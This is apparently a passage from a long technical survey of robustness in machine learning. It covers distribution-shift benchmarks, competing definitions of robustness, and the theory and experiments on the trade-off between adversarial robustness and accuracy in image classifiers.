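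Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. Effective robustness on artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on Recht's test, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was about zero. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One network trained on Google's 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Cutting the ordinary ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so quantity alone did not explain the benefit of larger datasets.

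Other benchmarks gave similarly discouraging results. WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, collects shifts from real applications, such as wildlife cameras in new places and satellite images from later years. In one task, models learn to spot tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. With ordinary training, their accuracy was about 93% on new slides from those hospitals and 70% on slides from another hospital. Existing methods for handling shift did not close such gaps.

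Many of those methods belong to domain generalisation, where an algorithm trains on examples from several sources, each labelled with its source, and then has to perform on a new source. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare the methods under equal conditions. Taori and colleagues note that plain training, which pools the sources and minimises average loss, did as well as or better than all eight specialised methods. Earlier papers had often compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned plain one. They also chose the final settings in different ways, which matters a great deal when no data from the new source is available.

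### CLIP and the variety of its training data

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that seemed to break the pattern. It learned from 400 million images on the web and their accompanying text. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the description that fits it best, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet. CLIP and a standard network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet's own test. On Recht's new test, CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, CLIP scored 88.9% and ResNet-101 scored 37.7%.

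In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of CLIP's training images was the main cause of its robustness. CLIP differed from earlier models in other ways too, and its use of language was a plausible alternative explanation. The researchers tested this by training models on ImageNet photographs with their original captions, and these models were no more robust than ordinary ones.

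That raised the possibility that CLIP's training data had already included the "new" conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *LAION-C*, and two studies by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues help to assess it. In 2023 they removed the images that most resembled the test images from LAION-400M, a public web collection, and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so CLIP does not depend on near copies. In 2024 they removed whole styles, and a model trained only on natural photographs did much worse on renditions. CLIP's ability to recognise a painted dog therefore seems to depend a lot on other paintings in its training data, even if none of them resembles the test picture.

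### Testing models that have seen most of the web

Blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures are common on the web, so ImageNet-C's distortions are no longer new to web-trained models. Li and colleagues responded with LAION-C, a benchmark of more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes. It uses six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures or covering it with stickers. LAION-C's distance from LAION-400M's images is about 70 on a standard measure for comparing image collections, while ImageNet-C's is about 40.

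Most of the 58 models that Li and colleagues tested did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. To check whether the distortions had simply destroyed the pictures, they trained one network further on the distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the images still contained enough information. They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best human on most of the distortions, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead.

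Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models really have become better at handling the unexpected. The evidence is good for artificial distortions, but Taori's results give reason not to assume that the improvement carries over to a new hospital. The models also made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues think they probably use cues such as background pixels, which may be absent when conditions change again.

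Distribution shift can still be defined when the training data covers most of the web. It is a difference in how often things occur, so it can exist even if the model has seen similar examples. A web collection may contain some photographs of moles from every make of camera, but in proportions that match no particular clinic.

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on a new test with its accuracy on a standard test from the same source as its training data. ImageNet is not such a test for CLIP, which makes the shift harder to measure. In 2023 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues proposed predicting a model's shifted accuracy from several standard tests at once, including one drawn from web data. Measured this way, much of CLIP's apparent advantage disappeared. CLIP is still as accurate on paintings as before, but its advantage comes largely from its training data and may not extend to conditions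 that the data lacks.

Hospitals are likely to be such a case, since most of their records are private, and data collected from the web cannot provide next year's base rate or a particular hospital's labelling rules. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 model at a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the set it was trained on, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. The periods overlap, so time is only one possible cause of the difference. The first figure may also have depended on which patients were in the training set, so the researchers re-divided the first set in 200 different ways.

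## Whether robustness is one property or several

Each of these four meanings of "robust" may have replaced the one before it, from free of overfitting to resistant to attack, then protective of the training data, and finally able to cope with changed conditions. The meanings may also have accumulated. In that case, two people who both want a "robust" model today may want different things, and it becomes important to know what those things have in common.

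### Whether the meaning shifted

The dates do not fit the sequence. Box used the word in 1953, and Tukey and Huber developed his idea into a field in the early 1960s. Dalvi's group studied attacks on spam filters in 2004. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006, seven years before Szegedy's group named adversarial examples. Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues published a standard collection of papers on dataset shift around 2009, but methods for handling drifting data predate Dalvi's paper. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) also traces concern with evasion to early research on spam filters and intrusion detection, before modern deep learning.

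But people sometimes began to call an idea robustness only after it had been introduced. Dwork's group presented differential privacy as privacy, and the paper linking it to robust statistics came three years later. Surveys of how researchers use the word are better evidence than these dates.

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, searched an engineering database for papers from January 2012 to July 2021 that combined deep learning and computer vision with any word beginning with "robust". They kept 53 studies of natural changes to images, such as noise or fog. Their search terms did not mention attacks, yet nearly half of the papers they rejected dealt only with attacks, so "robust" without further explanation often meant resistant to attack in this field. The 53 studies of natural changes go back to 2013, the year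 of Szegedy's paper, and their number rose steadily, so the two meanings developed over the same period. Drenkow and colleagues found that people also used the word for plain performance on held-back test data, which is what the doctor at the first clinic cares about. Formal definitions were "largely absent" from the 53 studies.

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, searched more widely and collected about 35,800 different papers from a similar period. That total is weak evidence of what robustness means, because the searches paired the word with others such as "transparency" and "knowledge", and only 1,800 papers remained after the researchers read the abstracts. They analysed 560 of these and summarised 380. They concluded that robustness is ill-defined and has two main branches, robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes. They quote a general definition,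 the insensitivity of a model's performance to errors in its parameters, but it describes neither branch, since both concern changes to inputs. They also list generalisation, which in one sense means the closeness of training and test error, as a widely used term in the robustness literature.

Neither review counts protection of the training data among the main meanings of robustness. This is only weak evidence that nobody used the word that way, because Drenkow and colleagues reviewed only computer vision, and Tocchetti and colleagues used no search terms about privacy.

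Textbook indexes are evidence against the first stage of the supposed history. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) report in *Beyond generalization* that the word "robustness" is missing from the indexes of three standard textbooks, by Hastie and colleagues (2009), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), and Goodfellow and colleagues (2016). All three discuss overfitting at length, so one would expect an entry if "robustness" had been the usual name for the absence of overfitting. But an index is a crude measure. Hastie's book has a section called "Loss Functions and Robustness", and Goodfellow's has one called "Noise Robustness".

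The older uses are still current. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an overview for wireless engineers, describes modern robust learning as characterised by adversarial training since the 2010s. Yet its list of robust training techniques also includes regularisation and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Adhikarla's 2023 definition requires only consistency, and so comes close to equating robustness with a small generalisation gap. In *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, Schenk and Kern (2024) found three current meanings of robustness: resistance to attack, resistance to changes between training and use, and the robust statistics of Huber and his successors. They write that these "overlap only a little".

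The evidence therefore suggests that "robustness" has gained new meanings while keeping its old ones. Resistance to attack became especially prominent in the 2010s, at least in computer vision, which may explain why the word's meaning seems to have shifted. Privacy fits this account least well, because its mathematical connection to robustness is well documented but there is little record of people using the word for it.

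### One definition with four blanks

Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for this scattered usage. People may need robustness for different purposes, the word may cover unrelated phenomena, or it may be a loose substitute for a better-defined concept such as generalisation. They accept the first explanation and reject the other two, because they think one definition fits the different uses.

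Their definition has four parts. The target is what must stay stable, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement of the target is acceptable. With *T* for the target, *M* for the modifier, *D* for the domain and α for the tolerance, the target is robust if and only if

*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*,

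where *d* measures the distance between the target as it is and the target after the change. The expression do(*M* = *m*) comes from the mathematics of causation. It means that somebody sets *M* to the value *m*, which is different from finding a case where *M* already has that value. The second clinic has a redder camera, but it also has different patients, so comparing accuracy at the two clinics mixes the two effects. Setting the camera means photographing the same patients with the other camera.

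Suppose that the program correctly classifies 88% of new photographs from the first clinic's camera, and would correctly classify 87%, 85% and 74% if the clinic used three other cameras. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points it is not robust, because accuracy falls by 14 points with the last camera. It becomes robust if the domain leaves out that camera or the tolerance rises to 15 points. A rare camera counts as much as a common one. Freiesleben and Grote use this to distinguish robustness from uncertainty estimation, which weights each possibility by how likely it is. They see little use in a domain that contains every possible change, since some source of data will always make the model fail. Because *d* is a distance, the formula also counts improvements. A camera that raised accuracy to 95% would violate the 5-point tolerance, which is surely not what a clinic wants from a test of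 robustness.

Almost anything in the process of building and using a model can be a target, as long as the modifier comes earlier. Freiesleben and Grote count the explanations some systems give for their outputs as targets. If a program highlights the edge of a mole in one photograph and the background in a nearly identical one, its explanation is not robust, even if it gives both photographs the same label.

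The table applies the four parts to the four complaints about the clinic's program. The first three rows follow Freiesleben and Grote's discussion, and the last extends it, because privacy is not among their targets.

| Meaning | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from overfitting | The program's average error | The sample of photographs used to measure it | The training set and other samples from the same source | The largest acceptable generalisation gap |
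| Resistance to attack | The program's accuracy | The pixel values of the photographs | Every change that the threat model allows | The largest acceptable drop from ordinary to robust accuracy |
| Changed conditions | The program's accuracy | The source of the photographs | A stated range of clinics, cameras and patients | The largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
| Protection of training data (extension) | The probability of each possible result of training | One person's record | The addition or removal of any record, whatever the others are | A factor of e^ε, plus δ |

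The first row needs an adjustment. The formula has to hold for every sample in the domain, but one possible sample of 500 photographs contains only ones the program gets wrong, so its error there is 100%. Learning theory avoids this problem by requiring the gap to be small with high probability rather than for every sample.

Freiesleben and Grote also hold that generalisation to new data from the same source is necessary for robustness but is not itself robustness. It is not enough because a model can generalise in this way and still do worse when the source changes, as the pneumonia models did in Indiana. They consider it necessary because robustness is relative to performance before the change, and a model that fails on ordinary data has more urgent problems. Their formula does not include this requirement, so a program that outputs "harmless" for every photograph would count as robust,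 since it is wrong half the time wherever half the moles are suspicious, regardless of the camera or attacker. Freiesleben and Grote exclude such cases by adding that an analysis of robustness is meaningful only for a model that generalises well enough. Elsewhere they describe a drop in performance on new data from the same source as a failure of robustness, which makes generalisation both a precondition of robustness and one variety of it. In Xu and Mannor's theory, generalisation instead follows from robustness, since an algorithm that is robust in their sense must generalise. The two claims are compatible only because they use "robust" in different senses.

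The privacy row fits the formula well at first. A patient's record can be a modifier because it enters the process before the trained program comes out. The formula also becomes differential privacy if *d* is the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between the logarithm of a set's probability with her record and without it. With δ = 0, the guarantee is then exactly *d* ≤ ε. In the survey about sunbeds, the corresponding distance between a user's answers and a non-user's was ln 3.

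Applying the formula to differential privacy raises difficulties when one asks what the formula is for. The formula starts from the actual state of affairs, but differential privacy has to hold from every possible starting point. A positive δ adds a second parameter, so one distance with one tolerance is no longer enough. The precondition about generalisation has no counterpart in differential privacy, since a useless program can be perfectly private. Stability also matters for a different reason. In the first three rows, the harm is a large change for the worse in the target itself, whereas in the last row it is what an outsider can infer from the change.

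### Whether a program that never changes its answer is robust

Other general definitions treat the "harmless" program differently. In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) adopt the principles that robustness is independent of accuracy and that a program that always gives the same answer is as robust as possible. Their basic measure is the probability that an input's label, correct or not, stays the same when the input is randomly altered in a specified way. For worst-case robustness, they count an input only if its label stays the same under practically every alteration.

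Tibo and colleagues keep the two properties separate but also connect them. Suppose that a program is right about 88% of photographs, and that the alteration changes the correct diagnosis in at most 1% of cases and the program's label in 4%. The program must then be right about at least 88 − 1 − 4 = 83% of the altered photographs, because it can be wrong about one only if it was wrong about the original, the correct diagnosis changed, or its own label changed.

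By contrast, Wang and colleagues' overview for wireless engineers sets two conditions for robustness. A small change in circumstances must cause only a small change in a system's loss (its error, for example), and the loss must stay below a fixed limit in all the circumstances considered. The "harmless" program meets the first condition but fails the second for any limit below 50%.

Three attempts at a general theory thus lead to different conclusions about the simplest possible classifier: it is perfectly robust, it is not robust, or the question is hardly worth asking. The theories differ on whether robustness requires a system's behaviour to stay the same or its performance to stay good. Tibo and colleagues argue that differences of this kind, not the experiments, explain some apparently conflicting findings about whether robustness reduces accuracy.

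### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general definition is very useful in practice. They wrote about the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust without specifying how to assess robustness. They start from the common idea that a model is robust if small changes in input cause small changes in output, and ask what counts as small and which output matters. A fuller definition might require performance to stay similar under small perturbations, but somebody still has to choose the perturbations, the measure of performance and how much performance may drop. Once somebody has chosen these, the definition applies to only one kind of case. They therefore ask, for every claim of robustness, what is supposed to be robust and to what.

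The choice of measure alone can determine whether a model counts as robust. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that get flagged. Tamponi and colleagues point out that a filter choosing videos for children needs high precision, because showing one harmful video is worse than leaving out several harmless ones, while a shop looking for thieves may prefer high recall. Suppose a clinic uses a program to find 100 suspicious moles. With the old camera, the program flags 100 moles, of which 90 are suspicious, so precision and recall are both 90%. With a new camera, it flags 60, of which 54 are suspicious. Precision is still 90%, but recall has fallen to 54%, so the program is robust to the change of camera when judged by precision but not when judged by recall.

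European standards bodies have adopted a technical report on neural networks that goes to the other extreme. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the report defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under any circumstances. If Freiesleben and Grote are right about unlimited domains, no useful system can meet that definition.

Tamponi and colleagues do not really oppose a single concept of robustness. They build on Freiesleben and Grote, agree that robustness depends on context, and name stability of performance as the principle behind all the definitions they survey. But this principle is narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's, which also allows explanations as targets, and it leaves out privacy.

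Many definitions leave out privacy in the same way. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as reliable predictive performance under specified changes in the input, whether or not an attacker causes them. This definition excludes both the patient's complaint and the doctor's. Schenk and Kern mention frameworks for trustworthy machine learning that list "privacy-preserving" and "robust" as separate goals.

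Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues state explicitly in the handbook entry *Robustness* that robustness does not usually cover unauthorised access that compromises privacy, but only problems that can lead to operational failure or damage. They assign failures under normal operation to a different concept, reliability, which again excludes the doctor's complaint. Whether their wording excludes the patient's case is arguable, because the outsider did not break in and one could call the exposure of a medical record "damage".

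Research on language models has moved definitions in the opposite direction. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, call robustness a collection of related capabilities and "not a monolithic property". They list seven dimensions, including resistance to attack, stability when someone rephrases a question, fairness under pressure and freedom from made-up facts. Their working definition requires consistent performance, reliability and adherence to intended behaviour when inputs, contexts or data change. If the developer intends the model not to repeat addresses from its training data, then leaking one in response to an unusual prompt is also a failure of robustness. Under this definition, nearly any fault can count if a change of wording triggers it.

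### What would show that robustness is one property

Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness has four blanks, so it fits many things, including the coffee machine and the immune system they use to introduce it. It also fits overfitting, attacks, changed conditions and, with some effort, privacy, but that is weak evidence that these have much in common.

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete until we say what it is robust to. Incompleteness is a lesser fault than ambiguity, and the word "robustness" can still have a meaning and may still name one property. Claims about solubility are also incomplete until we name the solvent. Sugar dissolves in water and not in cooking oil, yet nobody concludes that solubility in water and solubility in oil are unrelated. Freiesleben and Grote's definition helps make claims about robustness complete, because anyone who uses it to call a model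 robust must state a domain and a tolerance that others can check. But chemists also know why substances dissolve, and can predict from a molecule's structure which solvents will work. The definition of robustness doesn't let us make similar predictions from one row of the table to another.

A shared cause would be a reason to treat several kinds of robustness as one property. Freiesleben and Grote describe a popular explanation of adversarial examples, which is that models learn every pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns that people cannot see and that have no causal connection with it. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays was such a pattern. An attacker can alter it, and a new hospital may not have it. Schenk and Kern note that features which cause the outcome are often harder to manipulate and more stable over time. If this is right, resistance to attack and resistance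 to changed conditions are partly one property, and training a model to rely on causes should improve both. Overfitting and privacy may share a different cause, the influence of single training records, which Bousquet and Elisseeff's identity ties to the generalisation gap. On this view there would be two properties, one concerning changes to the inputs and the other changes to the training data.

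Even robustness to changed inputs may not reduce to one quantity. Drenkow and colleagues distinguish rare conditions in a model's usual environment, such as snow in Florida, from a change of environment, such as road signs in another country. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) proposes a single geometric account, in which a failure is an "escape" from the state a system was supposed to keep. The theory still has separate laws for several aspects of escape, including how much of the data is vulnerable, and Huang calls them "linked but non-identical".

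Taori's comparison of image models is the best evidence so far on whether the rows predict one another. In it, effective robustness on corruptions or attacks predicted effective robustness on natural shifts poorly, which counts against a single underlying property, at least in the models of 2020. But a weak correlation across models that differ in many ways can hide a real connection, because one training method may improve both kinds of robustness while another improves one and worsens the other. To settle this, researchers would have to change one thing about how a model learns and measure the effect on all four rows.

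## What resistance to attack does to accuracy on ordinary and changed data

Researchers can isolate the effect of adversarial training by training the same network on the same images with and without it, then comparing the results on ordinary images and under attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any colour value, both in training and in the attack.

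| Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

With ordinary training, the same network reached 92.2% ordinary accuracy but misclassified every image under attack at 8/255. In adversarial training at that limit, leaving half of each batch unaltered raised ordinary accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

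A clinic might reject this trade-off, since few, if any, of its photographs come from attackers. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable or comes from too little data, models that are too small, or poor training methods. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinarily trained networks on ImageNet and found a similar pattern, with the more accurate networks being easier to fool. Its fitted curve implies that raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the change per pixel that an attack needs.

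### An example in which the two must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution for which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Another *d* features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

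Suppose *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move that mean to −0.03*y*, which makes the average's sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't change the strong feature's sign, because that takes a shift of more than 1.

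Consider any classifier for such data. Let *u* be its error rate on ordinary examples whose strong feature is right, and *v* its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error rate on ordinary examples is

δ = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*.

After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked example whose strong feature is right therefore looks like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only when it would have got that ordinary one wrong, which has probability *v*. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked example whose strong feature is wrong right with probability *u*. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

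*pv* + (1 − *p*)*u* ≤ δ*p*/(1 − *p*).

The inequality holds because *p* is at least one half. If *p* = 0.95, the cap is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy then has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

More data cannot raise this cap, because it follows from the distribution the data is drawn from and applies to every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for slightly larger η, a support vector machine trained in the ordinary way is more than 99% accurate on ordinary examples and less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training makes it give the weak features zero weight, which brings both accuracies to *p*.

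The same paper reports cases where adversarial training does not lower ordinary accuracy. With few training examples, it sometimes raised ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, where it acted as a form of regularisation. On the full set of digits, with adversarial changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, ordinary accuracy was 99.4% with adversarial training and 99.3% without it.

### Fragile features in real images

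Whether the example says anything about photographs depends on whether they contain features like the weak ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that they do. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[*y f*(*x*)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

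E[min *y f*(*x*′)] > 0,

where the minimum runs over the permitted versions *x*′ of *x*. A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such features, since it rewards anything that helps to predict the label.

Their main experiment tested whether fragile features alone are enough to learn from:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a target label, such as "cat".
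2. Alter the image very slightly, until an ordinarily trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Add the altered image to a new training set with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Repeat this for the other images, and train a new network on the new set.
5. Test the new network on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. Yet with random target labels, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on the visible shape of a dog would then mislabel test images of dogs as "cat". Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned the pattern that the attack had added, and that pattern must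 also occur in real cats.

Gabriel Goh showed that the attack leaks a little information about robust features into the randomly labelled images, which accounts for some of the accuracy of models trained on them. The stricter version also avoids this problem. With fixed targets, the robust features point to the wrong label, so relying on them lowers accuracy.

Fragile features also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by attacks designed for the original network, as expected if they had picked up the same features.

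These features do not account for every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network cannot learn anything useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of parameters. Fixing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy, because the model does not have to give up a fragile feature that carries information about the label.

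### Whether real images force the choice

Accuracy and robustness can conflict when useful features are fragile, but a model might do equally well with robust ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether images of different classes are so similar that no classifier could resist attack on both. For CIFAR-10, they compared every training image with every training image of another class. The closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack can change a value by only 0.031, so no altered image could have come from both. The results were similar for three other image collections, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

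They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever any two possible images from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. The classifier measures the distance from a new image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. A change of at most *r* leaves the image within *r* of its own class and at least *r* from every other, so the answer stays right.

Tsipras and colleagues' example does not meet this condition, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its weak features can take any value. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

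The proof does not provide a usable program because it requires the set of all possible images in each class, and a developer only has examples. The measured distances also cover only the images in the collections, so the full classes could contain pairs that are closer together. Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that such pairs must be rare if the test sets contain none.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the more serious objection that a robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of data sources for which classifiers with 100% robust accuracy exist. One learning algorithm achieves 100% ordinary accuracy on every source, but none reaches an average robust accuracy of 51%. In each source, one fragile feature always reveals the label. The robust features also determine the label, but by a rule that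 differs from source to source. Real images are surely more regular than that, but the theorem shows that separated classes and high ordinary accuracy do not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned.

Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 93% accurate on attacked training images and 44% on attacked test images. They added dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and altered images. On photographs of house numbers, this raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% on attacked ones. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% on unaltered images, 2.6 points higher. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best TRADES network with dropout was still more than 7 points less accurate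 than an ordinary network.

### The amount of training data

An accuracy gap of almost 50 points between training and test images suggests that the network needs more training examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, even when an accurate and robust classifier exists.

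To see why, suppose that each photograph gives 10,000 measurements. Each measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, and the learner does not know which class has the positive average. The learner can build a linear classifier from a single labelled photograph by using its 10,000 measurements as weights, with their signs reversed if the label is −1.

On a new photograph, the score in favour of the correct label averages about 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,500, so mistakes are rare. But most of each weight is noise, and the average size of the weights is about 4. An attacker who can change each of the 10,000 measurements by 0.5 can lower the score by about 0.5 × 10,000 × 4 = 20,000, which flips nearly every answer. Averaging 25 labelled photographs removes most of the noise and cuts the average size of the weights to about 1.17. The same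 attack then lowers the score by about 5,800, and the answers stay right.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that in such a model one example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, while high robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√*d*, where ε is the attacker's limit and *d* the number of measurements. No learning algorithm can reach that accuracy with many fewer. But if the measurements are all 1 or −1, rounding each altered value to whichever is nearer undoes a small attack, so a few examples are enough. This may be why handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, are much easier to defend than colour photographs.

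The extra examples may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reasoned that robustness requires a network's answer to stay the same under small changes to an image, which can be checked without knowing the right answer. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images, used it to label 500,000 similar ones, and trained a robust network on both sets with the TRADES loss. Ordinary accuracy was 89.7% and robust accuracy 62.5%, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. In a similar experiment on house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with true ones added at most 1 point of robust accuracy. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the benefit of labelled ones on CIFAR-10.

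The extra images improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, which is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the trade-off. But the trade-off didn't disappear. An ordinary network trained on the same extra images reached 96.4% on unaltered images, almost 7 points more than the robust network.

### The size of the model

Another possible obstacle is that the networks are too small. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower limit on the number of parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in its input. If *L* = 10, moving the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 1.

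Suppose that there are *n* training examples with *d* values each, that the model has *m* parameters, and that σ² is the noise level, meaning the average variance in the labels that the inputs cannot explain. If the model's average squared training error is below σ² by an amount *t*, then with high probability

*L* ≥ (*t*/σ)√(*nd*/*m*),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. A model with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but *L* must be of order √*d*. Keeping *L* constant takes about *nd* parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or roughly 150 million.

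The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and makes three further assumptions:

- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them is close to its average for almost all inputs. This is true of normal distributions in many dimensions, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such sources.
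- The labels contain some noise.

The proof bounds the probability that a given function fits random labels. By isoperimetry, a smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it rarely outputs both labels as often as fitting the data requires. The probability that it fits all *n* examples is at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *m* parameters can represent roughly e^*m* distinguishable functions (again ignoring logarithms), so the probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(*m* − *nd*/*L*²). This is tiny unless *L*² is at least about *nd*/*m*.

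Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet would need between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had between 10⁸ and 10⁹. They called this discussion highly speculative. The estimate depends on a guess about how many dimensions natural images really occupy. Their theorem also measures changes to an image by Euclidean length, whereas most experiments limit how much each pixel can change.

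Later papers relaxed the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to inputs without isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers examples that depend on one another. The 2026 paper also restates the original theorem with its constants, including a factor of 1/512. With these constants, for images the size of CIFAR-10's and a model with as many parameters as examples, the guaranteed lower limit on *L* is at best about 0.1, which hardly restricts the model. The law therefore shows how the required network size grows, but not how large a particular network must be.

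The law also concerns how well a model fits its training data, not its robust accuracy on new data, and a large model can still be fragile. The law does not apply to a small model that does not fit the noise, for instance because its developers stopped training early.

### Robust overfitting

In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported what they called robust overfitting in adversarial training. Robust error on the training images keeps falling, but on test images it reaches a minimum well before training ends and then rises. Stopping near that minimum worked about as well as nearly all the refinements of adversarial training published since Madry's version. According to Yang and colleagues, early stopping was also the only standard remedy in the 2020 study that helped much.

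Robust overfitting connects the first two meanings of robustness. It is overfitting in the doctor's sense, but the error that rises is the worst-case error that concerns the security researcher, so measuring ordinary error would not reveal it. Very large networks still need extra regularisation to limit worst-case error, although double descent suggests that they need none.

Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, although a network that fits them does bend its boundary around individual images. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, using linear regression in which the true answer is an exact weighted sum of the features. The attacker may change an input by a vector of length at most ε, but only in directions that leave the true answer the same.

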